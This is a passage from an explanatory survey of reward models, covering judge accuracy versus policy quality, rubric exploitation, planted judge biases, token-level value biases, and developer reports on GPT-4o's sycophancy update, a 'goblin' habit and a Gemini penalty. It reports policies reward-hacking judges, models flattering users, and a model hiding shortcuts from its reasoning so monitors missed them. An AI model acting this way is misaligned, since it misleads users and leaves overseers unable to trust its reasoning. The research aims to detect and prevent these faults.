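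The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for a bad reason. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison and check whether each judge's reasoning matched it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasoning that did not match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

They then measured how well each benchmark score predicted the quality of the trained policies. On HelpSteer3, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with policy performance. A stricter score, which gave credit only when both the verdict and the reason were right, had a correlation of 0.95. The gap is smaller when RRM-32B is excluded. For the other six judges, the published results give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to most of these judges, but not to RRM-32B.

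Training a judge to give reasons that match the reference reasons also produced somewhat better policies. The 14-billion-parameter version of this judge raised the policy's average score from 53.9 to 61.7, while a judge trained only for correct verdicts raised it to 59.4. This is better evidence than the correlations that the reasons matter, because only the judges' training rewards differed. However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons, so matching them doesn't necessarily mean that a judge reasons well.

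### Reasoning judges that are accurate but train worse policies

In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov published the most detailed test of generative reward models, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They cite earlier evidence, including a 2025 conference paper by Xueru Wen and colleagues, that accuracy on fixed answers can be a poor guide to training. They examine whether this also applies to judges that reason before they decide.

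The researchers collected pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold evaluator. It relabelled about 22,000 other pairs, which the researchers used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the judges gave only a verdict, and the other half wrote out their reasoning first. The judges then compared new stories from a policy as it trained with DPO.

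Reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator on the fixed pairs more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. The lead was statistically clear in five of the eight settings.

Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version produced the better policy. Making the judge larger helped more consistently. A 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge produced a better 4-billion-parameter policy than any smaller one did, so a judge larger than its policy can still be worth using.

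One run shows overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions of change can be compared.

These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. The answer-only judges learned by copying the gold evaluator's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, so the training method may be responsible. The gold evaluator was also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family and may have shared quirks with the answer-only judges. It matched Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody checked it against people on the policies' stories.

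Raychev and colleagues also had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 (52.5%), which could easily be chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated answer-only policy began with the same line. The study is good evidence that the ranking of judges can change once training starts, but it does little to show that the winning policies wrote better stories.

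### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy trained on a rubric can earn points on the easy criteria while neglecting the important ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents this in medical advice. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rubrics scored as weighted sums. An AI judge then scored the model on coverage, using rubrics like those in training, and on appropriateness, using physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

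| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Coverage rose by about five points while appropriateness fell by 28. The trained policy's answers were four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

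Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length wasn't the main cause of the loss. Strengthening the KL penalty restored appropriateness only at levels that stopped the policy from learning. Grouping related criteria, and giving credit for a group only if an answer met all of them, recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording. The version in the table also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

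In the earlier warfarin example, the bleeding warning, the safer painkiller and the advice to ask a professional could form one group worth nine of the ten points. An answer that missed any of them would score at most 0.1. But answers A and B would then tie at 0.1, so the reward would no longer show which was closer to being good enough. Grouping reduces the incentive to collect easy points but gives a weak policy less to learn from.

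The remedy was also incomplete, because appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. Performance did not fall in every subject, and in creative writing both AI judges strongly preferred the policy trained on the weighted sum. The judges disagreed about science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%.

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced known biases by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. They tracked quality using the judge's score without the bonus. They tested four biases on two datasets, for a total of eight settings.

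The 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the favoured feature may have been too rare for the policy to find in the time available. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training, probably because rewarding good answers also made the feature more common.

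Exploiting a judge that rewarded self-praise made the policy worse at following instructions. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, whereas training with an unbiased judge raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher than the one trained with the unbiased judge. The planted bonus for self-praise was large and simple, so these experiments show how exploitation develops but not how common it is with ordinary judges.

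### A check before full training

These results justify a smaller check before a full training run. The check consists of scoring fresh answers from the policy, running a short trial, and tracking a separate evaluator's scores throughout. The experiments tested parts of this procedure, but none tested all of it as a way to choose a reward model.

A developer can start by sampling new answers from the policy and comparing the reward model's scores with human judgments of those answers. Small edits can then reveal what the reward pays for. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried this on answers to 300 medical cases:

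| Change to the answer | Effect on weighted-sum reward | Effect on grouped reward with cancelling conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed either reward by about 1 point, so deleting the key advice lowered the weighted sum by no more than a paraphrase could. The edits required no training and revealed the incentive behind the long, unfocused answers. But the researchers based the edits on the known behaviour of trained policies. Whether a developer could think of the right edits in advance is untested.

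Fresh answers from the starting policy can't reveal a reward model's errors on answers that policy rarely writes, so a trial run is useful. Best-of-N sampling takes the least compute, but it stays close to the starting policy, so a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should try that too. A short trial can miss problems. With Wang and colleagues' planted biases, a run of 100 steps would have exposed only two of the six cases of exploitation. Training the trial policy with a weaker KL penalty or a higher learning rate might expose problems sooner, though this is an inference from the overoptimisation curves. Such a trial might also reject reward models that would have been safe in normal use.

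The case for a separate evaluator is stronger. In the medical study, the planted-bias experiments and the creative-writing runs, a second measure showed a decline that the reward did not. The evaluator has to be able to detect the failures that could occur, since Arena-Hard missed the damage from self-praise. Where possible, it should also use a different model family and different labels from the reward model, because if it shares the reward model's errors, its scores will rise along with the reward.

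Stopping training when the two measures diverge is sensible, but one bad reading isn't enough reason to stop, because the gold rating in one of Raychev and colleagues' runs jumped from 414 to 542 in ten steps. A developer could save copies of the policy regularly, wait for a sustained fall and return to an earlier copy. The experiments show that the gold rating often peaks, but the researchers found the peaks afterwards, using the same evaluator that defined quality. Choosing the copy with the highest rating also favours copies that scored well through luck or the evaluator's mistakes, so developers should compare the chosen copy with the starting policy on new prompts.

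## Faults found in released reward models and deployed products

Benchmarks and trial runs mostly catch faults that someone thought to test for. Researchers can also search for the inputs that a released reward model scores highest and lowest, and developers sometimes trace a product's odd behaviour to the reward used in training.

### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduces exhaustive token search, which scores every possible one-token answer to a question. The search stops at one token because scoring every possible answer of any length is infeasible. The researchers chose ten open reward models from RewardBench's rankings, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on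 Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. The researchers then sorted the tokens by score and examined the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

Two small reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". It also ranked "sonder" highly, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and placed "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top, while its lowest-ranked entries were mostly code.

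Some words for groups of people also scored very low. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below every other token except the code fragment ".assertFalse", and the Gemma-based model put "blacks" near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the models learned to penalise the words themselves because they appear unusually often in answers that annotators rejected as harmful. A low rank can also be an accident, since "pathologist" had the same score as "blacks". But it is hard to justify scoring a word for a group of people below almost every code fragment, however the question is read.

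The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever. The resulting ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the first, so the scores measure more than how good a thing is. Many tokens scored badly on both questions because they aren't sensible answers to either. A few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", so noncommittal replies may earn a high score whatever the question.

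Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this, so the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. The effect remained in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best".

### Values inherited from the base model

The "love" and "freedom" models had learned from the same preference data, which suggests that their difference came from the language models they were built on. In the 2025 study, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly the ten reward models ranked tokens, but it explained little additional variation after the researchers accounted for the models' RewardBench rankings.

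In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test using a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, such as "family" and "friendship"). The same ten reward models scored 263 of these words, rather than their whole vocabularies, as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

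On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The reversal is evidence against a simple preference for familiar words, which would have favoured the same words on both kinds of prompt. With a second dictionary, the differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity didn't reverse, so they are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

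The effect sizes were 0.40–0.43 in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups' ranks follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.4 means that a random rank from the group with the higher average exceeds one from the other group about 61% of the time. The Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models favored communion words less strongly, with averages of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

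The difference existed before any reward modelling. When the researchers looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to the same words, they found the same pattern, even in versions that had received only pretraining. They then compared the two models across all the tokens they share, using the idea behind DPO's implicit reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, then log q − log p acts as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. But this ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the token's average probability:

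score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma answers with a particular word 10% of the time and Llama does so 50% of the time, the unweighted difference in log probability is 1.6. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a larger difference, 6.9. After weighting, the word scores 0.48 and the junk token scores almost zero.

By this measure, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

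### How much preference data does it take to remove the difference?

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then levelled off without closing. On a second dataset, they varied the number of preference pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank with more data, but largely closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

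That figure doesn't hold for every model. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model persisted even with the most data. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and this may have preserved its leanings too.

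One possible reason is that most preference pairs contain little information about the values in question. Training on a comparison of two recipes or two computer programs, for example, would do little to change how the model scores freedom against love. If so, developers who care about this balance would do better to collect comparisons that involve it than to buy more of the same data. The experiments show that the model families differ, but they don't show which is closer to what people want.

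### From one word to a whole answer

Exhaustive search quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues therefore used an optimisation method from jailbreak research to look for high- and low-scoring answers of several tokens, up to nine in one test. They found the same general patterns, but nine tokens is far shorter than an ordinary chatbot reply.

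Annotators also rarely compare one-word answers, let alone code fragments, so the reward model has had the least training on the answers at the extremes of the list. A policy that stays close to its starting point would almost never reply ".assertFalse". In a long answer, accuracy and detail might easily outweigh a slight preference for freedom or love.

Small leanings in a reward model can still matter when two answers are otherwise equally good. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 under the optimal policy. But Christian and colleagues inferred the effect on policies from the highest-scoring words and didn't train any policies. A better test would be to rewrite a page of career advice twice, once to stress independence and once to stress staying near family, and compare the scores.

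Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to look for more familiar biases. They made pairs of answers in which one version exaggerated a single feature: length, structure such as lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Preference models, including reward models, chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs, and their choices differed from people's in about 40%.

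The direction of the errors is more worrying than the 40% rate, since two people often disagree about as many pairs. The models and people differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points in how often they chose the exaggerated version. The features also had a slight negative correlation with human preference labels (−0.12) but a moderate positive one with a strong reward model's labels (0.36). Annotators have biases of their own, but these results suggest that the models had learned to favor such features more than people do.

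Rewriting an answer can't isolate a feature perfectly, because a longer answer usually says more, but training offers another kind of evidence. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples designed to counter the biases, the 20.5-point difference fell to 10.0 points, while disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed both the bias and its reduction.

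### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter ChatGPT's users, agree with their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

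For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. Testing each signal separately would not reveal the problem, because neither has become less accurate, so a developer has to test the combination that training will use.

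OpenAI ran four main kinds of check on the updated model:

| Check | What it measured | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good, and no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI put more weight on the favourable tests |
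| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | They weren't designed to catch excessive agreement with ordinary users |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

The user trial partly measured the same user approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to earn, so it was a less independent check than it appeared. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, that preference will raise both the reward and the trial result.

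Only the expert testers raised concerns, and some of them worried more about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, a risk OpenAI staff had been discussing for some time. The other results were favourable, and the company launched the update despite a few testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Based on what it had seen by Sunday, it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

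OpenAI promised six changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good.
- It might add a trial phase for users who volunteered to give direct feedback.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would improve its offline tests and user trials.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules.
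- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The six measures address the failure to catch the problem, but none concerns how the company chooses or weights reward signals.

OpenAI's account is good evidence of which checks failed, since the company knew what it had tested and decided. It is less conclusive about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI did not report a training run that removed only the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

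### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures to a specific reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this very alarming at first, but the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that "goblin" appeared mostly in responses using ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a user-selected option in which the model was instructed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of the word. The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

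OpenAI then compared how each reward signal had scored answers the model wrote for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, favouring answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This percentage measures how widespread the tendency was, but not how much higher those answers scored.

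A reward for one style can change a policy's behaviour in others. This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions. For example, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might double from 0.02% to 0.04% elsewhere.

Fine-tuning on examples written by an earlier model, a common practice, probably made this worse. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

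OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to discourage these mentions.

### An audit before training

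OpenAI made its comparison after the habit had reached users, but a developer could use the same method before training. The developer would sample many answers to each prompt from the starting policy, score them with the planned reward, and compare the scores of answers with and without a given feature. If answers with the feature consistently score higher across prompts, training will probably make the feature more common.

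Even a small difference in reward could matter. Suppose 1% of answers mention goblins and score 0.1 higher than otherwise similar answers. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy would mention goblins in about 2.7% of answers. A later round of training that started from that policy and used the same reward would raise the share to about 7%.

The comparison can't show that the word itself raises the score. Answers with goblins may also be more playful, and a reward for a nerdy style is supposed to favour playfulness. To separate the two, the developer could replace "goblin" with "small problem", leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again. If the score falls, the word itself was raising it. Otherwise, the higher score comes from something that tends to accompany the word, and filtering out goblins may only replace one habit with another.

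The developer must also know what to look for. One option is to run the comparison for every common word and phrase, which would extend exhaustive token search to full-length answers. With thousands of words tested, some would score higher by chance, so the developer would need to repeat the test on new prompts. Counting words would still miss habits that have no fixed wording, such as agreeing too readily.

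### A penalty in the wrong place

A reward can also do damage when a developer applies it to the wrong part of the output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also affected the reasoning it wrote before answering. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but it still took them, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

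A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The mistake made the model's behaviour harder to monitor, because developers read this reasoning to catch problems that the final answer doesn't reveal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays informative.

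Better preference labels would not have prevented this fault or the reversed sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. Developers need to check which text a reward applies to as well as which outputs it scores highly.

### Which faults become public

OpenAI and Google reported their own mistakes in these cases. Only they have the training records needed to trace a habit to a reward, but they also decide which findings and comparisons to publish. The blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of Google's report, that the report compares the new model sometimes with one predecessor and sometimes with another, so that the new model always wins. He considers the sycophancy results the clearest example. His complaint is a reason to be careful with a developer's claim that a problem has improved, but it doesn't cast doubt on the account of the misplaced penalty, which is unflattering to Google.

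Published cases also overrepresent faults that are easy to notice. "Goblin" is a rare and funny word, and OpenAI first measured its use because a safety researcher happened to notice it a few times and asked colleagues to include it in a check of verbal tics. If a reward had made the model slightly too confident about medical advice, no single word would have revealed it. These cases therefore can't show how often rewards go wrong, or whether flattery and odd metaphors are typical of the faults that remain.

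To establish the cause of a fault, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect reward and one without. Christian and colleagues made a similar comparison for base models, but their reward models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and repeating a full training run for a commercial model costs far more. OpenAI's goblin investigation is stronger than its account of GPT-4o because it compared answers to the same task and tracked the habit during training. But it didn't include a second model trained without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence that this reward started the habit is strong but indirect.
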